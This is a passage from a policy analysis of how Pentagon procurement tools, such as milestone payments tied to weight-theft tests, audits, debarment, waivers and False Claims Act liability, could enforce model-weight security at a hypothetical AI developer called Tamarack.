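| False Claims Act | Applies | Applies |
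| Procedure for disputes | Set by the Contract Disputes Act | As the parties agreed |

The officials who negotiate an OT therefore have to plan for failure before they sign. Payment milestones are a simple way to do this. The Pentagon could make one payment depend on a test in which an approved team tries to copy Tamarack's weights. If the team succeeded, Tamarack would have to fix the weakness and pass a second test before it was paid. The parties would also need to agree on who decides whether Tamarack passed. Under an ordinary contract, a company must normally keep working while it disputes such a decision, but under an OT it must do so only if it agreed to.

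Withdrawing an authorization is powerful because an agency cannot lawfully run the service without one. But a weakness in the training cluster would not normally be grounds for withdrawing the enclave's authorization.

Debarment could cost Tamarack the most, since it applies across the whole government. Its legal purpose is to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish them, so if Tamarack repaired its defenses and replaced the managers responsible, it would have a good argument for staying eligible.

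### RAND's four elements

Mitch and colleagues studied security regimes and identified four elements that make their rules work: a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, independent verification and effective enforcement. Companies complied less where one of these was weak. The researchers had little data on actual security, so their findings are better evidence about compliance than about whether the rules stopped attackers.

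**Institutional capacity.** In health care, the institution in charge of compliance is too small. More than a million organizations come under HIPAA, the federal law on health information. The number of federal investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60, while complaints and reported breaches rose. Frontier developers are so few that 60 people could inspect each of them thoroughly. But in procurement, responsibility is scattered among GSA, DISA, DCSA and DCMA, and none of them is in charge of protecting model weights.

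Requirements are procurement's weakest element, because the government has not yet published a binding standard for protecting model weights. One possible model is the federal program for high-risk chemical plants, which had to meet 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft, but could choose how to meet them. A similar standard would suit AI developers because they redesign their systems often. But officials would have to judge whether each company's plan is good enough and keep the standard current. Reviewers found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The program's legal authority then expired in 2023, so putting a standard in statute does not guarantee that it will last either.

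Under HIPAA, the government relied at first on self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organizations, it found many without basic safeguards for electronic records, much as the Pentagon's auditors did with defense contractors. Nuclear plant operators report incidents and performance figures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sends more inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems. An agency could do the same with Tamarack by collecting regular figures on who can copy the weights and how much data leaves the cluster, and inspecting when the figures look wrong. Procurement already has the necessary kinds of assessor, but nobody has yet instructed them to inspect the cluster.

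**Enforcement.** A developer that loses a federal contract can keep training models and selling them to everyone else, whereas a nuclear operator that loses its license has to shut down its reactor. The strongest penalty in Mitch and colleagues' procurement option is likewise the loss of authorization for federal use. Under their option for a new statute, fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and grow daily, and a regulator could halt the training of a model. Most of the programs they studied used penalties sparingly and asked companies for a repair plan first. They also used publicity. For example, the government lists every health data breach affecting more than 500 people on a public website. An agency could disclose that a developer had failed a security test without publishing the details, but it would have to reserve the right to do so in the contract.

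### The buyer's skill

Most contracting officers are not security specialists. Schoemaker notes that contractors had to protect controlled information starting in 2017, but the Pentagon did not set training requirements for its own staff until 2020. Three years later, the inspector general found that staff did not consistently complete the training. The Pentagon eventually accepted that it could not put skilled assessors in every contracting office and concentrated them at the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA).

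DCMA's assessors know NIST SP 800-171 well, but judging how well model weights are protected takes other skills. The government has people who know how foreign intelligence services break into networks. Mitch and colleagues suggest that teams from the NSA or CISA, which already test defense contractors free of charge, could also run test attacks on AI developers' systems. A program office buying Tamarack's model would not need such experts on its own staff, but it would need guaranteed access to them and a rule against ignoring their findings.

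*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs have depleted the acquisition workforce just as the strategy requires it to exercise more judgment. Its abstract gives no figures, but even a modest loss would matter in a specialty this small.

### Waivers for a product the buyer needs

The same strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive authorizations to operate, testing and contracting steps that slow AI adoption. *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that this turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. The board presumably cannot set aside a statute such as section 1513, but that section leaves the details to the Secretary of Defense, who could write exceptions into the framework.

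Some exceptions are sensible. The payment card industry lets a merchant depart from a rule if it can show that another measure achieves the same result. Tamarack, for instance, might have no hardware limit on outbound data but show testers that its software limit is just as hard to defeat. The weights would then be about as safe as the agency intended. But a waiver that let Tamarack skip the limit because the military wanted its new model this month would leave the weights exposed.

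Buyers also make exceptions without calling them waivers. When FedRAMP fell behind on its reviews, some agencies used cloud services that it had not authorized. The military reportedly kept using Claude after Hegseth's ban, so Tamarack could reasonably doubt that officials would stop using its model over a failed security test.

Smaller penalties are therefore more believable. The Pentagon could keep using Tamarack's current model but withhold a payment, give new work to a rival or refuse to deploy the next version until Tamarack passed. Any waiver could name the official who approved it, require temporary safeguards and expire after 90 days. All these measures are easier when the Pentagon has several suppliers.

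Repeated waivers would also weaken a later fraud case. Under the False Claims Act, a false statement must be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing that the company broke a requirement, the payment is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. If the Pentagon knew that hundreds of people could copy Tamarack's weights and kept paying the full price, Tamarack's lawyers could cite those payments in its defense.
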